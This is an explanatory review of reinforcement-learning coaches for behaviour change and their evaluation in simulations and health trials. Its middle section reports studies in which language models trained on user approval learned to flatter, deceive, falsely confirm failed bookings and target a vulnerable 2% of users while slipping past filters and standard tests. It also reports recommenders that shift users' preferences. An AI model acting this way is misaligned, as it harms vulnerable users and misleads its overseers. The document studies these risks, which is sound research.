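Nofshin and colleagues show that several more realistic models meet this condition. In one, people become less likely to quit as they approach the goal. In another, progress has several dimensions, such as strength and the ability to do daily tasks, which combine into a single distance. A third has several separate causes of quitting, such as pain or low motivation. A fourth includes interventions that backfire. The best policy is never to use them, as with interventions that have no effect. However, a coach would have to try them to find out that they backfire.

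The condition excludes some plausible people. Suppose a patient starts with enthusiasm, loses motivation in week five and recovers near the end. The best policy would be to leave the patient alone at first, because motivation is high rather than because the case is hopeless, then help, then leave them alone again. No chainworld fits this patient, because a chainworld patient who acts unaided far from the goal also acts unaided nearer to it. The second theorem also guarantees only that a suitable chainworld exists, so the coach still has to find it from a patient's behaviour before the patient quits.

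### Tests on simulated people

To find out how quickly a coach could do this, Nofshin and colleagues simulated 200 people with randomly drawn characteristics for 15 episodes each. An episode is one attempt at the goal, which ends when the person reaches it or quits. The coach began without knowing the person's characteristics. It drew many random sets of values for them, kept the set that best explained the person's behaviour so far, and used it to plan its interventions.

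They compared this coach with five others. One intervened at random, one always raised γ and one always lowered the burden. A model-free coach directly learned the long-run value of each intervention in each state, and a model-based coach estimated the chances of moving between states without assuming anything about how people make decisions. They also included an "oracle" with complete information about the person, as an upper limit.

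When the simulated people followed the chainworld model, the chainworld coach reached the oracle's level in the fewest episodes. The model-free coach needed at least 100 episodes to beat random choice. The chainworld coach also kept its lead when people moved around a two-dimensional grid that was equivalent to a chain, because it had no more parameters to learn on a larger grid.

The researchers then broke their assumptions one at a time, first mildly and then severely. The table gives some of the coach's average rewards in the sixth episode. Numbers closer to zero are better.

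| Broken assumption | Mild error: chainworld / best rival | Severe error: chainworld / best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the goal fluctuates | −5.5 / −14.8 | −6.9 / −14.7 |
| Burden of effort fluctuates | −14.5 / −14.4 | −36.0 / −33.4 |
| Chance of success fluctuates | −5.8 / −15.2 | −19.4 / −17.9 |
| Person doesn't always choose the best action | −7.2 / −16.0 | −24.3 / −23.4 |
| Coach misjudges the distance to the goal | −21.2 / −15.6 | −35.8 / −24.5 |

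Nofshin and colleagues count nine wins for the chainworld coach in the twelve tests with mild errors, though the averages they report favour it in ten. With severe errors, the averages favour it in seven. Most of its losses were narrow, and it did clearly worse only when its estimate of the distance to the goal was wrong. This matters because many apps, like LowSalt4Life 2, can't measure progress directly. A count of exercise sessions, for example, doesn't show how well the joint is healing.

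A fluctuating burden hurt every method, even the oracle. Nofshin and colleagues conclude that coaches should track things that predict burden, such as mood. That is sensible, but the burden test was also harsher than the others. The mild version moved each reward by up to 0.5 in either direction, which is a small change for a goal worth between 5 and 15 but a large one for a burden between 0.2 and 1.

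Two features of the simulations make the coach look better than it would with patients. First, the main results exclude everyone whom even the oracle could not bring to the goal. Nofshin and colleagues explain that this reduces noise and does not change the ranking of the methods, but it means the scores describe only people who could be helped. Second, a simulated person who quits starts again in the next episode, whereas a real patient who quits may never open the app again. By the sixth episode, the coach has watched the same simulated person make five complete attempts.

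### Impatience that changes with delay

The chainworld also simplifies how people discount the future. With a constant γ, each further step of delay cuts a reward's value by the same proportion. Experiments in behavioural science suggest that people are closer to "hyperbolic" discounters, for whom a reward t steps away keeps 1/(1 + ct) of its value, where c measures impatience. If c is 1, the reward keeps half its value after one step, a third after two and a quarter after three, so each further step cuts it by a smaller proportion.

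In *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025) asked whether a coach needs to model hyperbolic discounting. They propose that the coach instead treat the person as having a constant discount factor, γ = 1/(1 + c). For c = 1, γ is 0.5, so a reward keeps a half, a quarter and an eighth of its value after one, two and three steps. The coach then treats people as more impatient than they are, and is less likely to assume wrongly that they will manage alone. Under simplifying assumptions, including that moves are predictable and effort is no burden, they prove that this coach never misses an intervention the person needs.

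In simulations of 1,000 random environments, the coach had to learn how actions led from state to state. The coach with the deliberately wrong γ did better than coaches that tried to model hyperbolic discounting. The hyperbolic coaches predicted people's valuations more accurately, but their few mistakes led them to withhold help more often when people needed it.

Moore and colleagues assume that missing a necessary intervention does more harm than sending an unnecessary one, which merely annoys the user. That is reasonable in their model, where annoyance never makes anyone quit. BMRL also leaves out this effect. Each intervention wears off after one step, so a patient can't grow tired of badges, however many they receive. Nofshin and colleagues acknowledge that they left out habituation, which [trials with real users have to deal with](). Their model of why people quit therefore omits one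 of the likelier reasons for quitting an app, which is annoyance with the app itself.

### No results from people yet

No human took part in any of these experiments. *Leveraging Interpretable Human Models to Personalize AI interventions for Behavior Change* (Nofshin, 2024) described plans for a test with a flashcard app, which would measure whether users completed their target number of study sessions each week. *Human Models for Planning Behavioral Interventions with Reinforcement Learning* (Nofshin, 2025) described a study of BMRL in language learning as "ongoing". The publications listed on Nofshin's website in November 2025 included no results from that study.

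Research on other models gives only indirect support. *Beyond intuition*, a 2025 AlphaGalileo press release, reports that a separate study used reinforcement-learning models to steer behaviour "with surprising accuracy". That makes the general approach more plausible but does not test the chainworld. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related difficulty in chess, where a move that is best in theory can leave a human player in a position that is hard to handle, because people don't play perfectly afterwards. A chainworld patient, by contrast, always follows the best plan for their own numbers.

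### What an expert can read from the formula

A model-free coach stores a table of values that shows which intervention has the highest score but not why. A chainworld coach's choice can be explained in terms that a behavioural scientist would recognise. In the worked example, the explanation would be that the patient is two steps from the goal and discounts the future heavily, and that continuing is worth −0.4 to them without help but +1 with γ at 0.5. A physiotherapist who thinks that pain is the real obstacle can change the burden in the formula and see at once whether the coach's choice would change. Because the formula is exact, finding the windows doesn't require simulations.

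But the reason depends on the estimated numbers being right, and different numbers can produce the same behaviour. Compare the patient in the example with a second one, whose γ is 0.5 and who values the goal at 5 instead of 10. Each effort costs both of them 1. Without help, the second patient's values are +1.5 at one step, −0.25 at two and about −1.13 at three. If the coach can again raise γ by 0.2 or halve the effort, either intervention works at two steps and neither works at three. The two patients act identically in every situation the coach can create, even though the first is short-sighted and the second cares less about the shoulder.

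Nofshin mentions that observing behaviour in a single environment can't settle which of these two explanations is right. *Discovering User Types* (Ankile, Ham and colleagues, 2023) studies the problem using "behaviour maps", which plot the best policy for every combination of discount factor and confidence, meaning the person's belief that an effort will succeed. In one of its environments, a person can take a small reward nearby or walk further to a bigger one. The choice depends almost entirely on the discount factor, so watching it reveals little about confidence. The map is still useful to a designer, because it shows that raising the discount factor is more likely to change behaviour there than raising confidence. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate) addresses the same general difficulty for people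 who don't discount at a constant rate.

Observing people in several environments, or asking them, can narrow the possibilities. However, in the results of Moore and colleagues, the γ that produced the best interventions did not accurately describe the person, so an expert who read it as a measurement of impatience would be misled. The formula makes the coach's reasoning easy to inspect, but checking whether that reasoning fits a real patient requires other evidence, such as [statistical checks on deployed systems]().

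### The ethical conditions and the equations

Nofshin and colleagues write that anyone who applies BMRL must ensure the AI does not manipulate people. They require that the person already have a long-term goal and that the AI not change it. The mathematics does not enforce the first requirement, because the goal is whichever state the programmer labels as the goal. Every number in the worked example would stay the same if the programmer chose a renewed subscription as the goal instead.

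The model partly supports the second condition, because the coach can change γ and the burden but not the value of the goal. But this limit is only a choice about which actions to include. Nofshin and colleagues note that the formulas suggest other interventions, such as raising the person's motivation or highlighting the consequences of quitting.

An earlier model from the same group, described in *Modeling Mobile Health Users as Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2022), included more of these. It let the app make quitting feel worse, for instance with a "streak" that the user would lose, or raise the user's estimate of the chance that exercise will help. The true chance in the simulations was 0.6. For an underconfident user who put it at 0.1, raising the estimate corrects a mistake, at least up to 0.6. But the best policy also raised the estimate of a far-sighted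 user whose estimate was already correct. For an overconfident user, who put the chance at 0.9, the best policy left the estimate uncorrected and targeted the discount factor instead. The paper's example of such an intervention, a graph of the user's progress, is honest enough. But the model rewards the app for any belief that gets the user to exercise, whether or not it is true.

BMRL can exploit a false belief even without such interventions. The coach's help lasts for one step, but the person plans as if it will last all the way to the goal. Suppose the goal in the worked example is worth 8 instead of 10, and the coach halves the effort when the patient is two steps away. The patient expects both steps to take half the effort, which gives a value of +0.07, so they go ahead. If they knew that tomorrow's step would take the full effort, the value would be −0.08 and they would stay where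 they were. The patient acts on a mistaken forecast caused by the coach, which comes close to the hidden influence that Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum object to.

### A penalty for quitting

In a chainworld, quitting has a positive value for the person, but in the simulations the coach loses 50 points when the person quits. It gains 1 point when the person reaches the goal, and loses 1 point for each step with an intervention and 0.5 for each step without one. The coach therefore loses as much from a single exit as from roughly a hundred extra interventions. Nofshin and colleagues chose these rewards to encourage policies that reach the goal quickly, and another designer could choose different ones. But the scores in their tests measure how well the coach does by its own rewards, not how well the person fares.

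The model also has only one state for disengagement, which Shin and colleagues define as stopping the exercises, deleting the app or both. A patient who deletes the app but keeps exercising would count as a failure, as would one who stops because of another injury or because they decide the shoulder is good enough. Under the definition of "maladapted", a patient whose best plan is to stop short of the goal has faulty parameters, whatever their reasons.

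A constant discount factor makes that verdict harder to justify, because a chainworld patient's earlier and later wishes don't conflict, unlike those of the diner who gives in to dessert. If continuing isn't worth the effort from three steps away, the patient would have agreed a month earlier. The only evidence that this patient would rather continue is the goal they stated. A designer could add a "goal withdrawn" state that carries no penalty, but the app would have to ask patients whether they were in it.

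### Who gets no help

The coach's best policy also leaves alone the people furthest from the goal. If no intervention can work, sending one wastes effort and annoys the patient. But whether any intervention can work depends on the options the designers have provided. In the worked example, neither intervention is enough on its own when the patient is three steps from the goal. Both together would be enough, because with γ at 0.5 and the effort halved, the value is about +0.38. The patient would take that step, need one intervention at the next and finish without help. The coach never combines the two because the model allows only one intervention at a time.

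A human physiotherapist could offer the same patient easier exercises, set a nearer target or phone to ask what was wrong. A coach that followed the three-window policy would fall silent, and a struggling patient might take the silence to mean that all was well. The formula at least identifies the patients for whom the coach has no useful option, so an app could pass their names to the physiotherapist.

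Nofshin and colleagues recommend paying attention to fairness between groups, and the formula shows why. Suppose a second patient's shoulder heals slowly, so each effort succeeds only half the time, and everything else is the same as in the worked example. Two steps from the goal, continuing is worth about −1.07 to this patient. Raising γ improves that to −0.67, and halving the effort improves it to −0.38, so neither is enough. The faster healer gets help at this point and recovers, while the slower one gets none.

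## Simulations of systems that learn to exploit or change people

In BMRL, the coach's score depends mainly on whether the patient reaches the goal or quits. Many other systems learn from a person's response to each message, such as a click, a purchase or a thumbs-up. Good advice can earn a thumbs-up, but so can flattery, hiding bad news or gradually changing what the person likes. The learning algorithm receives only the score, so it can learn harmful behaviour that nobody intended. Researchers have studied this mostly in simulations, because training a system to exploit real patients would be hard to justify.

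### How personalisation removes the protection of the average

Suppose the shoulder app includes a chatbot, and patients rate its replies from 0 to 1. A patient asks whether it would matter if they stopped exercising for a month. If the chatbot answers honestly that the joint would probably stiffen, every kind of patient rates the reply 0.7 on average. If it flatters the patient by saying they have worked hard and know their own body best, the 2% who badly want reassurance rate the reply 1.0 and everyone else rates it 0.2.

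If the chatbot has to give everyone the same reply, flattery earns

0.02 × 1.0 + 0.98 × 0.2 = 0.216

and honesty wins easily. Flattery would win only if more than 62.5% of patients were vulnerable to it. But if the chatbot can tell the two groups apart, it can flatter the 2% and be honest with the rest:

0.02 × 1.0 + 0.98 × 0.7 = 0.706

Flattering only the vulnerable patients earns a higher average rating than being honest with everyone. Before personalisation, the other patients' low ratings for flattery had protected the vulnerable ones. The company would see the average rating rise by less than 1%, and 98% of patients could truthfully report that the chatbot was honest with them.

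In practice a system can only guess who is vulnerable. With these numbers, flattering a patient is the better strategy for the system if the chance that the patient is vulnerable is above 62.5%. Since only 2% of patients are vulnerable, a sign would have to be about 80 times as common among them as among other patients to raise the chance that high. A patient's age would not be nearly informative enough, but a message saying that the chatbot is the only one who understands them might be.

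Training a model on average preferences also fails some users. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives the example of a model for which 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats. Training on the average gives everyone direct answers. Gârbacea therefore favours personalisation, accepts that it brings a risk of manipulation, and proposes safety limits that no individual's preferences can override. Such a limit would protect the 2% only if a person or program could recognise the flattering reply as harmful.

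### Language models trained on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether ordinary training would produce this kind of policy. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then collected new conversations for the next round.

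The simulations used four settings. In the first, which resembled therapy, users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and liked being encouraged. In the second, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and gave bad ratings if the chatbot mentioned it. In the third, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. In the fourth, users asked political questions that revealed their own views.

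Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The trained models encouraged drug use and violence, told users that failed bookings had gone through, left out the dangers of smoking and agreed with extreme political opinions. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, also became much more harmful.

Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users vulnerable. Background notes described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The notes made the vulnerable users easy to spot, but the researchers report that the result held when the notes did not describe these users as gullible.

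Two kinds of safeguard worked poorly. Mixing standard safety examples into the training data had little effect on the harm, even when they made up 75% of the data. The second safeguard used another language model to filter out harmful conversations before training. Williams and colleagues tried four versions of this filter, which often helped, but none was clearly the best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the false claims of success, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by bringing up the weather at their destination. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline cases that got through.

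Standard tests also missed much of the problem. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on public tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). When only 2% of the therapy users were vulnerable, the trained and original models' scores no longer differed. The extra safety examples improved the scores without making the therapy model much safer, so relying on the tests would have given a developer false reassurance. A tester could hold thousands of conversations with such a model and never play the kind of user who triggers the behaviour.

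### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later work tested other kinds of approval. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. A language model with 20 personas played the audience and chose between competing messages, and the researchers trained each model on the winning messages. In one version, they also trained the models to predict the audience's comments.

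With this second method, the Llama model's sales pitches beat those of its untrained version about 56% of the time, while the share that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. The largest change was in the other model, Qwen, whose social media posts won 57.5% of comparisons while the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The Llama model's social media posts also became more popular, but they contained less disinformation than before. Both models wrote for a whole audience, so the increases show that misrepresentation and disinformation can rise even when a model cannot single out vulnerable people.

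Meta has tried something similar with real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict when users of the company's chatbot would react with a heart, which happened for about one message in a thousand. They then rewarded the chatbot for replies likely to get a heart, alongside its usual rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a small weight on hearts raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7% and a larger weight raised it by 28%. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell in the researchers' evaluations. People often use a heart to end a conversation, and a model trained too heavily on hearts began adding "Bye! Sending Love!" to its replies. But the most visible change in the versions that users saw was a more cheerful tone, which is far milder than encouraging drug use.

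In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found signs that real users' ratings sometimes reward more serious harm. They used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for exchanges that could give users false beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than average.

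This makes the ratings in the 2% example more plausible, at least in direction. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, which is well below 2% but would still be a large number of people for a popular chatbot. Sharma and colleagues measured mostly the potential for harm, since a transcript rarely shows what the user did next. They found a few users who regretted sending messages the chatbot had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me". The study is observational, so it does not show that training on ratings caused any of these exchanges.

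### Steering people in choice games

An older line of research did test deliberately trained steering algorithms on people. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, fitted a neural network to people's choices in simple games. They then trained a second algorithm, the adversary, to steer this artificial player, and finally used the adversary on new human players.

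In the first game, players repeatedly chose between two squares and sometimes received a smiley face worth one cent. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so neither was better overall, but its aim was to make players prefer one of them. The 157 players chose the target square 70% of the time. The adversary assigned rewards to the target when players were likely to choose it. It assigned rewards to the other square mostly when it predicted that the player would not choose it, so players didn't see those rewards.

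The adversary had learned from 484 other people and adapted to the current player using only that player's choices. Training on other people's data allowed it to personalise quickly, as a health app would need to. The adversary's success also depended on an accurate model of human choice. Against the artificial player, an adversary trained on a textbook learning algorithm reached only 58%, compared with 76% for the one trained on human data.

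The second game required no personal information. Players had to press a key when they saw common shapes and hold back when they saw rare ones. The adversary chose only when the rare shapes would appear, and it placed more of them towards the end, when players were more likely to make mistakes. The 139 players made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. A fixed schedule can therefore exploit a weakness that most people share.

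In the third game, players could invest money with the adversary over ten rounds. The experimenters tripled each investment, and the adversary decided how much to pay back. Two versions of the adversary differed only in their reward. The first was rewarded for earning as much as possible. It repaid generously at first to build trust, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. The second was rewarded for equal earnings, and the gap between its earnings and the players' was smaller than with random repayments.

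When announcing the study, CSIRO (2021), the Australian research agency where Dezfouli worked, quoted him calling the implications "potentially quite staggering". The experiments support a narrower conclusion because the players had little at stake and the adversary controlled almost everything they could learn about the game. A patient, by contrast, can ask a physiotherapist or notice that the shoulder still hurts.

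### Recommenders that change what people want

The players in the choice games wanted money throughout. A recommender system, which chooses posts or videos for a feed, may change what its users want. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, using simulated users whose tastes drifted towards those they expected the feed to satisfy. Some tastes made users more predictable, and so easier to engage.

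The researchers compared a short-sighted recommender, which maximised immediate engagement, with one that used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time. They scored each against three sets of preferences: those users had at each moment, those they started with, and those they would have developed under random recommendations. A third recommender also planned ahead, but its reward included all three scores.

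| Preferences used for scoring | Short-sighted | Long-term | Long-term, rewarded for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| After random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender earned the most engagement by shifting users' tastes to one predictable spot. Judged by the users' original preferences, its choices had slightly negative value. The third recommender avoided most of this, as expected from its reward, but its engagement was about 30% lower than the long-term recommender's, a loss that a company would need a reason to accept.

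Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that changing people's preferences would increase the recommender's reward. Their results show that a recommender can learn to change preferences when doing so increases its reward, but not how often this is the case in real feeds.

### What simulated users can and cannot show

Experiments with simulated users can prove that a behaviour is possible. When an ordinary training method finds and targets a 2% minority of these users, it shows that such targeting doesn't require a malicious designer. Simulations also let researchers repeat an experiment with one thing changed, such as the share of vulnerable users, and inspect preferences that no one can observe directly in real people.

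Two of the studies compared their simulations with people. In the game with the two squares, the adversary reached 76% against the artificial player and 70% against people. In El and Zou's test of the Llama model's sales pitches, people preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, almost exactly as the simulation had predicted. These results are encouraging for simulation, but they concern how well the influence worked. Nobody checked whether the people who preferred the new pitches came away with false beliefs about the products.

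A simulation can also understate harm. Carroll and colleagues trained a model of users on records of past behaviour, as a company would have to, and used it to train and evaluate a long-term recommender. The recommender's three scores added up to 7.17 under this model, but only 3.36 with the true simulated users. The model therefore made a harmful recommender look much better than it was, though it still ranked the recommenders correctly and so could help a company choose between them.

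The simulations also leave out much of what would happen in real use. Most conversations in the experiments of Williams and colleagues lasted one or two exchanges. A real traveller would eventually discover that there was no ticket, complain and perhaps never use the chatbot again. The system might then learn to stop deceiving people, if it were penalised for losing the customer, or it might learn to hide the failure better. The researchers tried conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to reveal much.

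### Which preferences should a system serve?

Better simulations would not settle what a system should aim for when it can change people's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process so that rewards depend on the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can change.

In the paper's main example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, but a recommender could turn him into a believer by showing him a conspiracy video. That first video is worth −100 to him, and each one after it is worth +100 because he now believes. If the system values each video by Bob's preferences at the time and adds up the values, two videos total zero and three total +100. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him, even though Bob would have objected to every video before his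 conversion.

The numbers alone aren't enough to judge this wrong, because they would be the same for a patient who hates the first exercise session and then comes to love exercise. Many people would be grateful for that change. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement should count, and each has a drawback.

| Preferences that the system serves | Attraction | Cost |
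|---|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The person living through a moment judges it | It can pay to make people easier to please |
| Those the person has at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Those the person had at the start | There seems to be no reason to change them | Old views get locked in, and the system may still change the person |
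| Those the person would have developed without the system | Allows for ordinary changes of mind | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences further, and some harmful influence remains |
| Those at each moment, but with a ban on influencing them | Rules out influence on preferences | Doing nothing may be the only option left |
| Those of the present moment, ignoring the future | The system does not plan to change anyone | Quick tricks such as clickbait still pay, and the system is less useful |
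| One set chosen as correct | Gives a clear standard | Someone has to choose it, and serving it can still change the person |
| All those the person could come to have, each of which must rate the system at least as good as doing nothing | No version of the person ends up worse off | Doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy |

Recommenders that maximise engagement over time come closest to the first rule. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its finished replies resembles the second, which helps explain why such training can reward flattery.

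The third rule can fail, although it looks safest for the shoulder app because the patient chose the goal at the start. Carroll and colleagues show how with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves his initial preferences pushes him to become one. He turns out to hate the life, but the assistant keeps pushing because the original Derek would have wanted it to.

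No planning horizon avoids the problem either. A recommender that looks only one step ahead can't plan to change someone's tastes slowly, but it will use clickbait because it ignores the resulting loss of trust. One that looks further ahead can learn to avoid clickbait, but it also has enough steps to benefit from converting Bob. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for permanent changes between two sets of preferences. If the changed person yields a higher average reward than the unchanged one ever could, a system that follows the first rule and plans far enough ahead will always do best by making the change, because the initial loss of reward is spread over more steps.

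These difficulties arise even though the analysis assumes that the system knows every preference and how it will change. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose wishes change without having a theory of how to do it. They also note that their framework can't directly express what people think about the change itself. A patient might be glad to have come to enjoy exercise and still object to an app that brought this about by making them feel guilty.

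## Randomised health trials of learned messages

Several research teams have tested learned messages on people who wanted to do what the messages encouraged, such as walking more, taking their medication or brushing their teeth properly. If these people improve, the learning is only one possible cause. Someone who knows that a phone is counting their steps may walk more without any messages, so a trial needs a control group that receives none. Almost any message can also serve as a reminder, so the trial needs another group that receives messages picked at random. The benefit of learning which messages to send is any improvement beyond what the random messages achieve.

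### DIAMANTE: learned messages against random ones

DIAMANTE, a Californian trial for people with diabetes and symptoms of depression, compared control, random and adaptive groups. Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues (2024) analysed 168 participants over 24 weeks in *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*. Everyone received a weekly text asking about their mood, and the control group received nothing else. The other two groups could also get two texts a day, one with feedback, such as the previous day's step count, and one with motivation, such as a suggestion to visit a local park. The random group received randomly chosen messages. In the adaptive group, a contextual bandit using Thompson sampling chose the type of feedback, the type of motivation and one of four times of day. It was designed to raise the participant's step count over the following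 day, which is much closer to the participants' own goal than the app openings rewarded in LowSalt4Life 2.

Aguilera and colleagues fitted a straight line to each group's daily step counts. The final column of the table shows each group's starting level plus its gain.

| Group | Daily steps at the start | Gain over 24 weeks | Daily steps at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 3,197 | 606 (19%) | 3,803 |
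| Random | 3,698 | 59 (1.6%) | 3,757 |
| Control | 3,480 | 136 (3.9%) | 3,616 |

Random messages did no better than the weekly question about mood. The adaptive group gained about 550 more steps than the random group. The 95% confidence interval (the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well) was about 270 to 830.

The adaptive group ended only 46 steps above the random group, as the final column shows, which makes this less impressive. It had started lowest, averaging 2,277 steps on the first day against 3,471 in the random group. The differences at the start were small enough to be due to chance, but they leave two explanations open. The learned messages may have led people to walk more who would otherwise have kept walking little, or the adaptive group may have happened to start during a bad spell and then returned to normal. The statistical model also allowed for some people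 walking more than others, but not for some people's walking rising or falling faster than others'. Leaving this out usually makes the interval around a trend too narrow, because one person's six-month recovery from an illness, for example, counts as 168 days of evidence for the messages.

The adaptive group also received more messages, about 310 per person over the trial against 262 in the random group, or 18% more. "No message" was one of the options, and the algorithm rarely chose it. The adaptive group went without feedback on 6.0% of occasions, compared with 19.5% in the random group, and without a motivational message on 9.3%, compared with 24.3%. An algorithm can legitimately learn to send more messages, so this doesn't invalidate the trial as a test of the whole system. But the extra steps may be partly due to the number of messages as well as their content. The 262 random messages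 seem to have had no effect, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

The researchers also recruited only 195 of the 276 participants they had planned for, partly because the pandemic closed the clinics to recruitment for months. They then analysed the results separately by where participants had joined. Among the 63 recruited through San Francisco's public clinics, steps in the adaptive group rose by 30.6%, significantly faster than in the other groups. Among the 105 recruited online, steps in the adaptive group rose by 12.2%, and the three groups did not differ significantly. The evidence that learned messages beat random ones therefore comes largely from the clinic patients, with only about twenty in each group.

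### REINFORCE: learned messages against none

*The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024) reports REINFORCE, a trial of learned messages with 60 patients at a Massachusetts hospital who had type 2 diabetes and high blood sugar. All the patients received electronic pill bottles that recorded each opening. For six months, 29 of them also received a daily text chosen by a contextual bandit, whose reward was the share of the day's doses the patient took. The 31 control patients received no such texts.

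Patients who got the texts took 74.3% of their doses on average, and the others took 67.7%. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, the gap grew from 6.6 points to 13.6, with a confidence interval from 1.7 to 27.1. Some adjustment was reasonable, because the patients who got texts had more medications to take and fewer of them had a firm habit of taking their pills. But the adjustment roughly doubled the gap, so the result depends heavily on which adjustments the researchers chose. Adherence also varied so widely between patients that the raw gap has a margin of error of about 15 points either way.

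Even if the full 13.6-point difference is real, it measures the benefit of learned texts over no texts, and a fixed daily reminder might have done as well. Lauffenburger and colleagues acknowledge this and say they left out a generic-message group partly to test the intervention at its strongest.

The records do show how the algorithm's choices changed. It could vary five features of a text:

- whether the text stressed the benefits of taking the medication, the dangers of not taking it, or neither
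- whether it told patients on how many days they had taken their medication in the past week
- whether it mentioned loved ones
- whether it was a reminder or gave information
- whether it asked a question to make the patient reflect

At first the algorithm favoured warnings about the dangers, but later it sent more positive or neutral texts. Patients took 91% of their doses on days when the text included feedback on the past week, compared with 76% to 81% on days with the other features the researchers listed. That difference is hard to interpret because the algorithm decided who got feedback and when. One of its inputs was whether the patient had already taken that day's medication, so patients may have taken some of these doses before the message arrived. Such averages can be misleading. For example, adherence was higher on days with warnings (81%) than on days with positive messages (76%),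 yet the algorithm moved away from warnings.

The researchers also sorted the 29 patients by what they seemed to respond to. Nine did best with feedback, four did best with feedback or mentions of loved ones, and sixteen responded equally to everything. These groups are too small for firm conclusions, and Lauffenburger and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. But if the pattern is right, most patients had little to gain from matched content.

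### PEARL: the same number of messages for everyone

A much larger trial sent the same number of messages to every group that received nudges. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2025) tested nudges on American users of Fitbit activity trackers rather than on patients. The earlier trials of personalised exercise apps that it reviewed had between 13 and 220 participants, whereas PEARL enrolled 13,463 and analysed 7,711. For 60 days, three groups received one nudge a day and a control group received none. The first group received nudges chosen at random. The second received more nudges on topics selected using a survey at the start, so participants who reported trouble with planning got more nudges about planning. For the third, a bandit chose among six topics and two times of day, using data from everyone in the group. The table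 shows how the change in daily steps differed between groups.

| Comparison | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Learned nudges against none | +296 | +210 |
| Learned nudges against random ones | +218 | +147 |
| Learned nudges against survey-based ones | +238 | +135 |
| Random nudges against none | +78 | +63 |

In the first month, learned nudges did significantly better than each of the alternatives, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce differences so large. This is the best evidence so far that learning which message to send can add a benefit when groups receive the same number of messages. However, the researchers had named four comparisons in the second month as their main test, and none showed a significant difference. The gain was also modest, at 218 extra steps a day, which is about 4% of what participants walked beforehand, or roughly two minutes of walking.

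Nudges based on a one-time survey of participants' obstacles had no measurable advantage over random ones, although behavioural scientists had designed the survey and the nudges to fit together. Participants gave the worst ratings to nudges about their physical surroundings, which often assumed pavements or stairs that they didn't have. Choosing nudges by observing participants' responses gave at least a temporary advantage.

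*NudgeRank* (2024) describes a system that sent nudges on a similar scale, 1.12 million in 12 weeks. In one group, people who got nudges walked 6.17% more than people who did not, and in another they walked 1.89% more. As in REINFORCE, the comparison was with people who got no messages, so we can learn little from the results about the value of choosing messages well. Recipients opened only 13.1% of the nudges.

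### HeartSteps and the fading effect of messages

A micro-randomised trial randomises each occasion on which an app could send a message, so every participant sometimes gets one and sometimes doesn't. By contrast, a conventional trial compares one group of people with another. Klasnja and colleagues proposed micro-randomised trials in 2015 because theories of behaviour were too coarse for designers to use in deciding exactly when to send a message.

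HeartSteps, an app that encourages walking, was an early example. Over six weeks, 44 adults could receive suggestions at five times a day, which they chose themselves. Each time, the app first checked whether the person was available, because a suggestion to walk is no use to someone already walking. It then randomly chose to send nothing (40% chance), suggest a walk (30%) or suggest a break from sitting (30%). The outcome was the number of steps taken in the next 30 minutes. With up to 210 occasions per person, even a small group yields thousands of comparisons. Because the random choice did not depend on mood, weather or workload, these balance out between the occasions with and without a suggestion.

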